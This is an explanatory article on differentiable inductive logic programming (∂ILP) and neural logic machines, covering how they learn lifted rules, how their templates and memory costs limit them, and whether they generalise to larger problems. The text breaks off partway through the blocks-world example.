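# Neural logic machines and differentiable inductive logic programming: learning rules that hold for problems of any size

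## What do these systems promise that ordinary neural networks lack?

Differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP) and the neural logic machine (NLM) are machine-learning systems that learn logical relationships from examples. Both use gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes to numerical weights to reduce the error on the examples. Unlike the weights of an ordinary network, theirs determine rules, and the system applies the same rules to every object in a problem, however many there are. Evans and Grefenstette, at DeepMind in London, presented ∂ILP in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). Dong, Mao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, Google and ByteDance, presented the NLM in *Neural Logic Machines* (2019).

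Researchers hope that both systems can train on small problems and then solve larger ones. Dong and colleagues, for instance, trained neural logic machines on family trees of 20 people and tested them on trees of 100. We need a few terms from logic to explain why this might work, and why there is no reason to expect it from an ordinary network.

### Facts, rules and the learning problem

A *predicate* is a property or relation that is true or false of objects, and its *arity* is the number of objects it takes. For example, zero(X), "X is zero", has arity 1, and succ(X,Y), "Y is the next number after X", has arity 2. Capital letters are variables that can stand for any object, and numerals and lowercase letters name particular objects. Applying a predicate to named objects gives a *ground atom*, such as succ(0,1), which is a statement with no variables.

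A *rule*, or definite clause, is an if-then statement with one conclusion, the head, and one or more conditions, the body. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, give a familiar one:

```
grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)
```

Read from right to left, with the comma as "and", the rule means that if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y, then X is a grandparent of Y. It doesn't refer to any particular person. Dong and colleagues call such rules *lifted*, meaning that they apply to all objects alike, so the grandparent rule holds in a village as well as in a household.

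*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is the task of finding rules like this from examples. An ILP problem consists of background facts, positive examples and negative examples, all ground atoms. A solution is a set of rules that, together with the background facts, entails every positive example and none of the negative ones. Evans and Grefenstette illustrate this with the even numbers. The background facts are zero(0) and succ(0,1), succ(1,2) and so on up to succ(9,10). The positive examples are even(0), even(2) and so on up to even(10), and the negative examples are even(1), even(3) and so on up to even(9).

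It is easy to get this wrong. The rule even(X) ← zero(X) yields even(0) and leaves the other five positive examples unexplained. The rule even(X) ← succ(Y,X), which makes a number even if it comes after some other number, picks up those five but lets in all the odd numbers as well. One set of rules that works is this:

```
even(X)    ← zero(X)
even(X)    ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X)
succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
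```

The predicate succ2, "Y is two more than X", does not appear in the facts or the examples. The learner has to create it to define evenness, a step called *predicate invention*. The second rule is also recursive, since even occurs in both its head and its body.

*Forward chaining* applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. The first round yields even(0) and all the succ2 atoms, such as succ2(0,2) and succ2(1,3). The second round derives even(2) from even(0) and succ2(0,2), and the third yields even(4). The same three rules yield even(10) in the sixth round and, given enough successor facts, even(100) in the fifty-first. The number of successive rule applications that a conclusion needs is its *inference depth*.

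A program that just lists even(0), even(2) and so on entails every positive example and no negative one, but it is useless for a number not on the list, such as 12. ILP systems avoid such programs by using a language bias, which is a restriction on or preference among the programs the system may produce. Typically, the bias favors a short general program over a long list of special cases. ∂ILP excludes such lists entirely, because its rules may not contain the name of any particular object.

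### Three ways a test can differ from training

Machine-learning researchers usually test on a random share of the data that they set aside, so the test problems resemble the training problems. In an *out-of-distribution* test, they deliberately use problems from a different distribution. For ∂ILP and the NLM, these problems are usually larger than the training problems, but a problem can be larger in more than one respect, and a test can be out-of-distribution without using larger problems.

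A problem can be larger because it has more objects. Dong and colleagues trained the NLM to find shortest paths in graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges) of up to 12 nodes and tested it on graphs of 50. They kept the start and target at most 5 steps apart in training and at most 4 in testing. The test graphs were about four times as big as the largest training graphs, but the reasoning they required was, if anything, slightly shorter.

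A problem can require deeper inference without having more objects. In Evans and Grefenstette's rules for reachability in a graph, X is connected to Y if there is an edge from X to Y, or if there is an edge from X to some Z that is connected to Y. If one of ten nodes is a hub, joined to each of the other nine by edges running both ways, two rounds of forward chaining find every connected pair. If the ten nodes form a line instead, connecting the two ends takes nine rounds. In the even-number problem, a bigger number means both more objects and more rounds, so testing on numbers above 10 after training on 0 to 10 tests both kinds of growth.

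The third possibility is a different mix of inputs. Evans and Grefenstette trained models on pairs of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the left digit was smaller than the right. They withheld certain pairs of numbers from training, so a model might see many 2s and many 4s but never a 2 beside a 4. The test problems were no bigger or deeper than the training problems, but they included new combinations. The ordinary neural network used for comparison solved the task reliably when it had seen every pair, and got steadily worse as they withheld more pairs. It had no way to infer 2 < 4 from 2 < 3 and 3 < 4.

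### The complaint against ordinary networks

The best-known illustration is humorous. *Fizz Buzz in Tensorflow* (Grus, 2016) imagines a job candidate who insists on using a neural network to answer a stock interview question, which is to program the children's game FizzBuzz. Players count upwards, replacing multiples of 3 with "fizz", multiples of 5 with "buzz" and multiples of both with "fizzbuzz". The network receives a number as ten binary digits, passes them through one hidden layer of 100 units, and picks one of four outputs. Grus trained it on every number from 101 to 1023 and tested it on 1 to 100.

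The network got ten of the hundred numbers wrong. It left seven multiples of 3 (21, 42, 69, 81, 84, 87 and 93) as plain numbers, and it labeled 32, 53 and 100 "fizz", when the first two should have been plain numbers and 100 should have been "buzz". Its ninety correct answers beat the 53 it would have scored by printing every number unchanged, but the errors show that it had not learned the rule. In binary, 21 and 53 differ in a single digit, and the network left 21 as a plain number and labeled 53 "fizz", when the reverse is correct. Evans and Grefenstette report that the network failed on the withheld numbers on every run.

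By the distinctions above, this test uses a different mix of inputs, with test numbers smaller than the training numbers. Grus withheld no numbers between 101 and 1023, so his experiment cannot show whether the network has trouble with low numbers in particular or with any unfamiliar number. The network could not be tested on numbers above 1023 because it has ten inputs, and 1024 has eleven binary digits.

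Evans and Grefenstette explain the failure with a phrase from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. They write that a standard network suffers from a "propositional fixation", meaning that it memorizes particular instances and misses the general pattern. McCarthy (1987) made a narrower point in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, where he discussed a network that classified rooms from features such as whether the room contained a stove. Every feature was a predicate of arity 1 applied to the same fixed object, the room. He asked how such a system could learn to identify a butler's pantry, which people recognize by its position between the kitchen and the dining room. That position is a relation among three rooms, and the network had no inputs that could express it. Learning it might require building an entirely different network.

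The narrower point fits FizzBuzz rather well. Each of the ten inputs to Grus's network is a statement about one digit of one number. A child would use the rule that every third number is a fizz. That rule relates one number to another, and the network never receives two numbers together.

An older and more general version of the complaint dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that networks of simple connected units could not be the right account of the human mind. Their main evidence was what they called *systematicity*. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might understand one but not the other, because each phrase can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference by saying that the two sentences have the same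 parts in a different arrangement, so a speaker who can handle one arrangement can handle the other. They think thoughts work the same way, so a mind that can represent a as larger than b can also represent b as larger than a.

Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a network that would lack this. It represents the thought that John loves the girl as a bundle of features: "John as the one who loves", "loves" and "the girl as the one loved". If each feature is a primitive unit, "John as the one who loves" is as unrelated to "John as the one loved" as it is to "has a handle", so learning about John as the one who loves doesn't help with John as the one loved. A modern network is in a similar position with the withheld digit pairs.

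They made a separate argument from *productivity*, the capacity to deal with an unlimited number of cases. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can handle a longer problem with more tape and the same program. Adding units to a network changes its connections, and therefore the machine itself. Grus's missing eleventh digit is a small example of this. Roughly, systematicity concerns new combinations of inputs, and productivity concerns larger problems.

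This argument was about human minds, and it gives no error rate for any particular network. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allowed that a network might *implement* a system of symbols and rules, and ∂ILP and the NLM take this approach. Both systems are networks in the sense that gradient descent trains them, but their operations apply rules with variables.

By 2017 there was also engineering evidence that neural networks could fail on problems larger than those they were trained on. Evans and Grefenstette describe earlier networks that learned procedures such as addition. After training on numbers of length 10, they might still succeed at length 20, but their performance deteriorated at length 100. Dong and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, fail to sort arrays only slightly longer than those in training.

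### What the authors promised

Symbolic ILP, which searches for rules without a neural network, already learned lifted rules from few examples, and people could read those rules. But it handled wrong or unclear data poorly. Evans and Grefenstette aimed to keep ILP's strengths and add neural networks' tolerance of such data. Dong and colleagues had somewhat different goals.

Evans and Grefenstette claim that ∂ILP can learn from few examples, and they attribute this to the restrictions on the form of its rules. Their even-number problem has eleven labelled examples. Dong and colleagues make no such claim for neural logic machines, which they trained on between 50,000 and 200,000 examples for each family-tree and graph task.

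Both systems are meant to learn rules that hold for problems of any size. Evans and Grefenstette state this more strongly, calling ∂ILP "doomed to generalise" because it can express only general rules. They argue that there is no number at which a correctly learned program would start to fail, and they tested this on FizzBuzz, learning "fizz" and "buzz" as separate tasks. Dong and colleagues claim that an NLM can learn lifted rules from small problems, such as sorting short arrays, and apply them to large ones. This claim covers the number of objects but not the depth of inference, because the number of layers in an NLM limits how many steps of deduction it can perform.

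Of the two systems, ∂ILP is the one that tolerates wrong labels. Under the strict definition of an ILP problem, a solution must fit every example. If 7 is wrongly listed as an even number, the correct rules no longer count as a solution, because they do not entail even(7). ∂ILP instead minimises the total error, and one wrong label adds only a little to it. Evans and Grefenstette promised reasonable performance with up to 20 per cent of the training examples mislabelled.

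Both papers suggest that their systems could work from images. In *Learning explanatory rules from noisy data*, an account for general readers, Evans and Grefenstette (2018) used the example of a footballer who simply sees that the ball is at her feet, but passes it to a particular striker because she reasons that the striker is unmarked. Neural networks are good at this kind of perception, and logic is good at this kind of reasoning. For ∂ILP, they fed the rule learner the output of an image classifier already trained on handwritten digits. Dong and colleagues trained the classifier and the NLM together in a preliminary example.

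Of the two systems, only ∂ILP produces readable rules. It learns a weight for each candidate rule, and keeping the rules with substantial weight gives a program in the notation used above. Evans and Grefenstette concede that a long program full of invented predicates is harder to read, though still easier than a large table of decimals. An NLM produces such a table. Its rules remain implicit in the weights, and Dong and colleagues left extracting a readable version to future work.

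Neural logic machines (NLMs) promised to scale to tasks with more complex rules. Their main demonstration is the blocks world, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks into a target configuration. Just defining whether a given block should be moved takes nine hand-written rules, not counting any for where to put it. In traditional inductive logic programming (ILP), the search for rules grows exponentially with the number of rules, so people usually have to write templates that narrow the search for each task. NLMs were meant to learn without templates. Evans and Grefenstette had already named the need for templates as the key weakness of existing ILP systems, including ∂ILP.

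## How does differentiable inductive logic programming learn a rule?

∂ILP searches for a program by choosing rules from a finite list. A person sets limits on the form of the rules, the system generates every rule within those limits, and gradient descent adjusts weights on the rules until the heavily weighted ones explain the examples. Some earlier symbolic ILP systems also generated a large set of candidate rules. They gave each rule an on/off switch and set the switches with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true/false values that meet a list of constraints. Evans and Grefenstette kept the list but replaced the switches with continuous weights, because gradient descent can only adjust quantities that can change by small amounts.

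The simplest worked problem has four objects, a, b, c and d, and three background facts, p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,d), which link the objects in a line. The learner has to define a predicate q that is true of X and Y whenever a chain of p links leads from X to Y. The six q atoms that fit this definition, such as q(a,b) and q(a,d), are positive examples, and the other ten are negative.

### The template and the candidate rules

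The limits the person sets form the *program template*. It lists the auxiliary predicates the learner may invent, with their arities, and sets the number of forward-chaining steps, T. It also gives two *rule templates* for each predicate to be learned. Each rule template specifies only how many variables the body may contain that are not in the head, and whether the body may use predicates that are themselves being learned.

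In the line problem there are no auxiliary predicates and T is 3. The first rule template for q allows no extra variables and only the background predicate p in the body. The second allows one extra variable, Z, and requires a learned predicate in the body, so the rule must be recursive because q is the only learned predicate.

The system then generates every rule that fits. Each rule body must have exactly two atoms, no predicate may take more than two arguments, and no rule may contain the name of an object. The generator also discards rules with a head variable that is missing from the body, rules whose head reappears in the body, and duplicates that differ only in the order of the body atoms.

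For the first rule template, the body can use only p(X,X), p(X,Y), p(Y,X) and p(Y,Y). There are ten ways to choose two of these if the same atom may appear twice. Two of the ten never mention one of the head variables, which leaves 8 rules. The second rule template leaves 58. This pair, one from each list, solves the problem:

```
q(X,Y) ← p(X,Y), p(X,Y)
q(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)
```

The repeated atom in the first rule is padding, to bring the body up to two atoms.

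Evans and Grefenstette say that two of these restrictions cost nothing. One is that every learned predicate has exactly two rules. They are right about this, because a predicate that needs three rules can keep one and hand the other two to a helper predicate of the same arity. The other is the two-atom body, on the ground that helpers can also break up a longer body. This is not always possible when the helpers can have an arity of at most 2. Cropper and Tourret (2019), in *Logical reduction of metarules*, prove that no combination of two-atom rules over predicates of arity 1 and 2 unfolds into this one:

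```
s(X,Y) ← m(V,W), f(X,V), g(X,W), h(Y,V), k(Y,W)
```

If all five body predicates meant "is a friend of", the rule would pick out two people who have two friends in common, where those common friends are also friends with each other. Moving a single atom into a helper predicate only renames the atom, so the body still has five. Any other split needs a helper with at least three variables, but ∂ILP allows at most two. Its limits on body length and arity are each mild alone, but together they exclude some ordinary relations.

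### One weight for each pair of rules

With 8 candidates for the first rule of q and 58 for the second, there are 464 possible definitions. ∂ILP keeps a table W of 464 weights, one for each pair, and turns them into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

```
prob(j,k) = exp(W[j,k]) / (sum of exp(W[j′,k′]) over all pairs)
```

The results are positive and add up to 1. Raising one pair's weight therefore lowers the probability of all the others.

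Giving each rule its own weight would take only 66 numbers, and Evans and Grefenstette tried that design first. They abandoned it because training kept getting stuck on the harder tasks. Two rules for the same predicate produce values for the same atoms, so the system had to merge two weighted results by keeping the larger value for each atom, and it lost the information in the smaller one. In the final design, the system merges the results of the two rules in each pair before it applies any weight. It then adds up the weighted results of all the pairs, which avoids discarding the smaller values at that step.

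### One step of inference

∂ILP represents its conclusions so far as a *valuation*, a list that gives each ground atom a value between 0 and 1, interpreted as a probability. At the start, every background fact has the value 1 and every other atom has 0.

Each candidate rule acts as a function from one valuation to another. Take the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y). In ordinary logic, r(x,y) follows if there is some object z for which both p(x,z) and q(z,y) are true. ∂ILP replaces "and" with multiplication and "there is some z" with a maximum:

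```
r(x,y) = max over z of  p(x,z) · q(z,y)
```

Evans and Grefenstette work through an example of this with two objects, a and b. The values are p(a,a) = 1.0, p(a,b) = 0.9, q(a,a) = 0.1, q(b,a) = 0.2 and q(b,b) = 0.8, and all other atoms have the value 0.

| Conclusion | With Z = a | With Z = b | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(a,a) | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| r(a,b) | 1.0 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
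| r(b,a) | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
| r(b,b) | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0 |

No weight belongs to a particular object. The system works out which atoms each conclusion can depend on before training starts. Training then involves only looking up values, multiplying them and taking maxima, and gradients can pass through all three operations.

Other ways to extend "and" to values between 0 and 1 include the Gödel version, which takes the smaller of the two values, and the Łukasiewicz version, which takes their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. All three agree with ordinary logic when the values are exactly 0 or 1, but they pass back different gradients.

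If p(a,b) = 0.9 and q(b,a) = 0.2, the Gödel version gives 0.2. A small change in p(a,b) doesn't affect this result, so training gets no signal about p(a,b). The Łukasiewicz version gives 0.1 and a signal about both values, but when they add up to less than 1, it gives 0 and no signal about either. This is usual early in training, when most learned atoms have low values. The product gives 0.18 and responds to a change in either value. Evans and Grefenstette tested all three versions on their 20 symbolic tasks and report that the product consistently did best. In their figures, it did at least as well as both alternatives on 19 tasks, but on the "buzz" task the Gödel version succeeded more than twice as often.

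### Combining the rules over several steps

To carry out one step for the predicate q, ∂ILP applies all 464 pairs of rules to the current valuation. Within a pair, each q atom takes the larger of the values that the two rules give it. The system then averages over the pairs, weighted by their probabilities:

```
new = sum over pairs (j,k) of  prob(j,k) · max( rule j's value, rule k's value )
```

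Finally, it merges the new value y of each atom with the value x that the atom already had:

```
merged = x + y − x·y
```

This is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Evans and Grefenstette first tried taking the larger of x and y, but found that this hindered gradient flow.

The formula for merging values can raise an atom's value when a step only repeats an earlier derivation, even though there is no new evidence. Suppose that only one pair of rules derives a certain atom from the background facts, and that this pair has a probability of 0.5. After one step the atom has the value 0.5. The second step derives it again from the same facts, and the merged value is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. After the third step it is 0.875.

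After T steps, the system takes the value v of a labeled atom and computes the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −log v if the atom is a positive example and −log(1 − v) if it is a negative one. If the value is 0.72, the loss is about 0.33 for a positive example and 1.27 for a negative one. The system then backpropagates the loss through all T steps and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights, which are the only thing training changes.

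Evans and Grefenstette start from random weights and train for 6,000 steps. Each step uses a random subset of the examples, which adds noise that helps training escape poor solutions. They then extract a program by keeping every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary.

### A predicate that nobody labelled

The loss covers only the predicate to be learned, so any auxiliary predicate has to get its meaning indirectly. The authors' example of this is cyclicity in graphs. The background facts are the edges of two small graphs, and the labels mark each node that lies on a cycle, meaning that some path leads from the node back to itself. The template allows one auxiliary predicate of arity 2, called pred. One of the programs that ∂ILP learned is:

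```
target(X)  ← pred(X,X)
pred(X,Y)  ← edge(X,Y)
pred(X,Y)  ← pred(X,Z), pred(Z,Y)
```

Here pred(X,Y) means that some path leads from X to Y, and its second rule joins two paths into a longer one.

The training data contained no examples of pred. If target(X) has too low a value for a node on a cycle, the gradient increases the weights that would raise it. Some of these weights are on the definition of target and others on the definition of pred, so the two definitions develop together. The recursion is essential because a cycle can have any length, and a fixed set of rules without recursion can follow paths only up to some fixed length.

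### Memory

∂ILP applies every pair of candidate rules to every ground atom at every step, and it must store the results to compute gradients. Evans and Grefenstette give two formulas for the main computing resources this requires. Let n be the number of ground atoms, C the number of objects, and R the total number of rule pairs across the learned predicates.

```
valuations kept for each step:          2 · n · T · R   numbers
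tables for the products and maxima:     3 · n · C · R   numbers
```

The second formula includes the factor C because the extra variable Z can stand for any object. The number of ground atoms is at most the number of predicates times C², plus one for an always-false atom that the system uses as padding.

The line problem has two predicates and four objects, so n is 2 × 16 + 1 = 33, and R is 464. The table gives the results of the formulas for this problem and for versions with more objects, using the same template with T = 3 and four bytes per number.

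| Objects | Ground atoms | Valuations | Product tables | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 91,872 | 183,744 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 100 | 20,001 | 56 million | 2.8 billion | 11 gigabytes |
| 1,000 | 2,000,001 | 5.6 billion | 2.8 trillion | 11 terabytes |

Running the weighted model on ten times as many objects takes about a thousand times as much memory. The two-rule program it produces does not need 464 pairs of rules, so it can run on far larger problems.

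The computing resources ∂ILP needs explain several of its limits. The number of ground atoms for a predicate of arity 3 grows with the cube of the number of objects, so a single such predicate over 100 objects would add a million atoms. Evans and Grefenstette therefore left out a chess problem that others had used to test ILP, because it needs arity 3, and a robot waiter problem, because it was too large. They also did not try standard ILP datasets such as Mutagenesis, which concerns chemical compounds. Their 20 symbolic tasks all have small training sets.

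Later systems have tried to reduce different factors in the formulas. Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, reduced the number of weights by giving one to each possible body atom rather than to each pair of rules. This allowed up to 150 learned predicates in a single run.

Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, introduced NEUMANN, a system that stores the connections between atoms and rules in a graph. They describe earlier systems as keeping a table with a row for every ground atom and a column for every *ground rule*, a rule with objects in place of its variables. In NEUMANN's graph, each ground atom and each ground rule is a node, and edges join a rule only to the atoms it mentions. With 1,000 ground atoms and 10,000 ground rules, the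 table would have 10 million entries and the graph 11,000 nodes. Much as in ∂ILP, NEUMANN uses products for "and" and a smooth approximation of the maximum for "or", but it passes the values along the edges.

NEUMANN uses gradients to estimate which candidate rules are promising and generates new candidates from those, so it also avoids listing every rule a template allows.

Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, take a similar approach in a logic engine for graphics processors. They represent candidate rules as sparse bitmasks, which are compact records of the atoms each rule involves, instead of dense tables that grow with the cube of the number of objects. Avoiding this cubic growth would remove the main obstacle in the table above. But they describe this part of their engine as a beta version that is sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, and they did not use it in their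 rule-learning benchmarks, so those benchmarks don't show the saving or how well the sparse version learns.

### How much of the answer is in the template?

The number of rule pairs, R, is the factor the user controls most directly, and a narrow template keeps it small. A template that describes the solution more precisely reduces the computation needed for the search, but it also leaves less to learn. Critics of ILP have long complained that the person who writes the template does much of the difficult work.

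Evans and Grefenstette answer by comparing their template for even numbers with what Metagol needs for the same task. Metagol is a symbolic ILP system, and its users supply *metarules*, which are rules with blanks for the names of the predicates. For even numbers they are:

```
P(A)   ← Q(A)
P(A)   ← Q(B,A), P(B)
P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), Q(C,B)
```

These fix the position of every variable, and the second one specifies the form of the recursion. ∂ILP's template is less specific. It allows one auxiliary predicate of arity 2, defined by a single rule with one extra variable and only background predicates. The target predicate has two rules. One has no extra variable and uses only background predicates, and the other has one extra variable and can use learned predicates. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), which presents a later symbolic system, describes ∂ILP as using metarules only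 "to an extent".

The template gives less information than Metagol's, but it can still give a lot. The counting rules that gave 8 and 58 above leave 3 candidates for the first rule of even, 38 for the second and 39 for the rule of the auxiliary predicate. That makes 3 × 38 × 39 = 4,446 possible programs, few enough for a computer to test one by one. The template already limits the program to one auxiliary predicate, a relation between pairs of numbers defined without recursion. Evans and Grefenstette also ran the task with a template in which the auxiliary predicate has arity 1. ∂ILP then found a different program, in which the auxiliary predicate means "odd" and each predicate is defined through the other. The person's choice of arity therefore determined which of the two programs ∂ILP found.

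For "buzz", Evans and Grefenstette also gave the learner, as background facts, the relations "two more than" and "three more than", which it had learned for "fizz". It then needed only one auxiliary predicate, which combined the two relations.

Purgał and colleagues tested how much this help matters. They gave every learned predicate the same generic template, which let each rule use any available predicate and one extra variable, and they allowed ∂ILP exactly as many learned predicates as each task required. They ran their own implementation of ∂ILP on 17 tasks, most of them from the original paper. Evans and Grefenstette had reported success in 92.5 per cent of runs on the list-length task with their tailored template. With the generic template, the success rate was 0 per cent on that task, the grandparent relation and multiples of 3. The two tasks on multiples of 5 did not fit into the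 graphics processor's 46 gigabytes of memory.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Purgał and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps instead of 6,000 and changed other details. ∂ILP still always learned "less than or equal to", and it learned even numbers in 70 per cent of runs. But "less than or equal to" needs only one learned predicate, so a single table of weights covers every possible program, and Purgał and colleagues remark that ∂ILP is then essentially doing a brute-force search. The drop from over 90 per cent to zero on list length and grandparents is hard to explain by training details alone. On tasks that need several learned predicates, ∂ILP's success evidently depended heavily on the tailored template.

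There are two known ways to rely less on hand-written templates. The first is to search over templates as well as rules. Evans and Grefenstette listed templates in order, starting from the smallest, and ran them in batches on a large cluster of machines. This removes the human hint, but they admit that the method is brute force, and they give no success rates for it. *Resource Constrained Dialog Policy Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (2020), which applies ∂ILP to dialogue systems, notes that templates often need manual tuning. It suggests starting with the templates that generate the fewest candidate rules.

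The second way is to give the learner far more predicates than it needs. Purgał and colleagues ran their own version, with one weight for each possible body atom, on the same tasks with 150 learned predicates, all using the generic template. Given only zero and the successor relation, it learned multiples of 3 in 91 per cent of runs and multiples of 5 in 61 per cent. It still learned list length in only 25 per cent. They explain that gradient descent has difficulty learning relations between two objects that go through a third, and the results for two simple sums fit this. The system learned "Y is X + 2", which needs one such relation, in 99 per cent of runs, but learned "Y is X + 4", which needs two, in 4 per cent.

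This abundance weakens one of ∂ILP's guarantees. Evans and Grefenstette argue that their system must generalise because its rules cannot name objects. But a learner with enough auxiliary predicates can describe an object without naming it:

```
one(X) ← zero(Y), succ(Y,X)
two(X) ← one(Y), succ(Y,X)
```

Continuing in this way, it could define each even number up to 10 separately and list them all as even. The ban on names does not prevent this, but ∂ILP's template does, because it allows too few predicates. Purgał and colleagues therefore checked their programs on numbers up to 20 after training on numbers up to 10. They found that such memorising was rare, perhaps because short general programs are more common among the possible solutions than long specific ones.

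### A fixed number of steps

The template also fixes T, which limits the weighted model but not the program extracted from it. In the line problem, forward chaining derives q(a,b) in the first step, q(a,c) in the second and q(a,d) in the third, so T = 3 is just enough. If we add a fifth object e and the fact p(d,e), deriving q(a,e) takes a fourth step, so the model with T = 3 gives q(a,e) the value 0 even if all its weight is on the correct pair of rules.

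The two rules have no such limit. We can apply them until a round adds nothing new. This must eventually happen because the rules cannot create new objects, so there are only finitely many ground atoms to derive.

How soon a fixed T becomes too small as problems grow depends on the learned rules. The cyclicity program joins paths to paths, so the longest path it can find doubles with each step. With T = 6, it detects cycles of up to 16 edges. If its last rule had been pred(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), pred(Z,Y), which adds one edge at a time, the limit would have been 5 edges. Both programs are correct for graphs of every size if they run until they can derive no new facts.

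A user could raise T for a larger problem, since the weights do not depend on T. This is safe if training has put nearly all the probability on one pair of rules for each predicate. Otherwise, the merging formula lets small errors build up over the steps. Suppose that a wrong pair of rules keeps a probability of 0.02 and derives a false conclusion directly from the background facts. After 5 steps the false conclusion has a value of about 0.10, which is harmless. After 50 steps it has a value of about 0.64 and would count as true.

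Purgał and colleagues call a solution *fuzzy* if the weighted model gives the right answers but the program made of its highest-weighted rules does not. With their generic template, ∂ILP's weighted model passed the test for connectedness in a graph in every run, but the program extracted from it was correct in only 24 per cent of runs. They report that fuzzy solutions typically work with the number of inference steps used in training but fail on unseen inputs.

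Evans and Grefenstette avoided most of this with their tailored templates. They report that on tasks without errors in the data, a run that does not get stuck ends with all the probability on a single choice of rules. The model and the program then derive the same facts within T steps, but only the program can run for more than T steps.

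## How does a neural logic machine reason over objects?

A neural logic machine (NLM) keeps a table of truth values for each predicate and computes new tables from old ones, layer by layer, until the last layer produces a table for the predicate it is learning. Gradient descent adjusts the small networks that compute the tables. Unlike ∂ILP, an NLM has no list of candidate rules.

### Predicates as tables

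Take a world with three blocks and the ground. Block a sits on b, and b and c sit on the ground. The predicate IsGround has arity 1, so its table is a row of four values, 0 for each block and 1 for the ground. The predicate On(X,Y), "X is directly on Y", has arity 2, so its table is a grid:

| On(X,Y) | Y = a | Y = b | Y = c | Y = ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = a | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X = b | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
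| X = c | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| X = ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The diagonal is empty because Dong and colleagues leave out every entry that repeats an object. A predicate of arity r over m objects therefore has m × (m − 1) × … × (m − r + 1) entries, which is 12 for On. This loses no information, because a fact such as p(a,a) can go into a separate predicate of arity 1. A predicate of arity 0 is a single value for the whole problem, such as whether any block sits on another.

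The network stacks predicates of the same arity, so C predicates of arity 2 form a block of numbers with shape [m, m−1, C]. The input values are 0 or 1, and any fact missing from the input counts as false. Later tables hold values between 0 and 1, which are read as probabilities, as in ∂ILP.

The form of the input matters for larger problems. To sort an array of n numbers, the NLM treats each slot of the array as an object. For each ordered pair of slots, it receives six truth values, which record whether the first slot's position is smaller than, equal to or larger than the second's, and the same for the numbers in the slots. The input therefore has the shape [n, n−1, 6]. In the blocks world, the n blocks and the ground each count as two objects, one in the current arrangement and one in the target arrangement. The network receives the same three comparisons for each of four properties: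 which arrangement the object belongs to, its identity number, and its horizontal and vertical coordinates. This gives the shape [2n+2, 2n+1, 12], or 123,624 values for 50 blocks.

The NLM receives relations between blocks, such as "left of", instead of their coordinates. A horizontal coordinate of 50 would fall outside the training range of a network trained on at most 12 blocks, but "left of" is true or false however many blocks there are.

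### What one layer does

Each layer has one unit for every arity from 0 to the breadth B, the highest arity the network represents. The unit for arity r uses the previous layer's tables of arity r−1, r and r+1. Two operations convert the tables of arity r−1 and r+1 to arity r.

*Expand* adds a variable. It turns a predicate p(X) into q(X,Y) by copying the value of p(X) once for every other object Y. *Reduce* removes the last variable. It turns p(X,Y) into two predicates of X. One takes the maximum over all Y, which corresponds to "there is some Y", and the other takes the minimum, which corresponds to "for all Y".

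The unit then *permutes* the arguments. For the pair (a,b) it collects the values at (a,b) and also at (b,a). For a triple there are six orders. Finally, a small neural network turns the collected values for each tuple of objects into the values of the new predicates for that tuple. In symbols, where O[i,r] stands for the tables of arity r that layer i produces:

```
I[i,r] = Concat( Expand(O[i−1,r−1]), O[i−1,r], Reduce(O[i−1,r+1]) )
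O[i,r] = sigmoid( MLP( Permute(I[i,r]); θ[i,r] ) )
```

Concat places the tables side by side, MLP is the small network, θ[i,r] is its weights, and the sigmoid function squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Dong and colleagues used 8 new predicates for each arity and layer in all their experiments. For arity 2 in a middle layer of a breadth-3 network, the shapes are:

| Step | Shape |
|---|---|
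| Expanded from arity 1 | [m, m−1, 8] |
| Already of arity 2 | [m, m−1, 8] |
| Reduced from arity 3 (maximum and minimum) | [m, m−1, 16] |
| Side by side | [m, m−1, 32] |
| With both argument orders | [m, m−1, 64] |
| Output of the small network | [m, m−1, 8] |

Xiao, Kaelbling and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning*, give the rule son(X,Y) ← male(X), parent(Y,X) as an example that needs only one layer. Expand turns male into a predicate of pairs. After the permutation, the small network has four values for each pair: whether X is male, whether Y is male, whether X is a parent of Y, and whether Y is a parent of X. It only has to give a high output when the first and last values are both high.

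In Dong and colleagues' experiments the small network has no hidden layer, so each new predicate is a weighted sum of the inputs passed through the sigmoid. A weighted sum can express "and", "or" and "not", but not "exactly one of p and q". An NLM can express that in two layers by computing "p and not q" and "q and not p" in one layer and joining them with "or" in the next. Depth therefore limits the complexity of the logic as well as the number of inference steps.

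### Which blocks can move?

Dong and colleagues use two rules to define a moveable block:

```
Clear(X)    ← for all Y, not On(Y,X)
Moveable(X) ← not IsGround(X), Clear(X)
```

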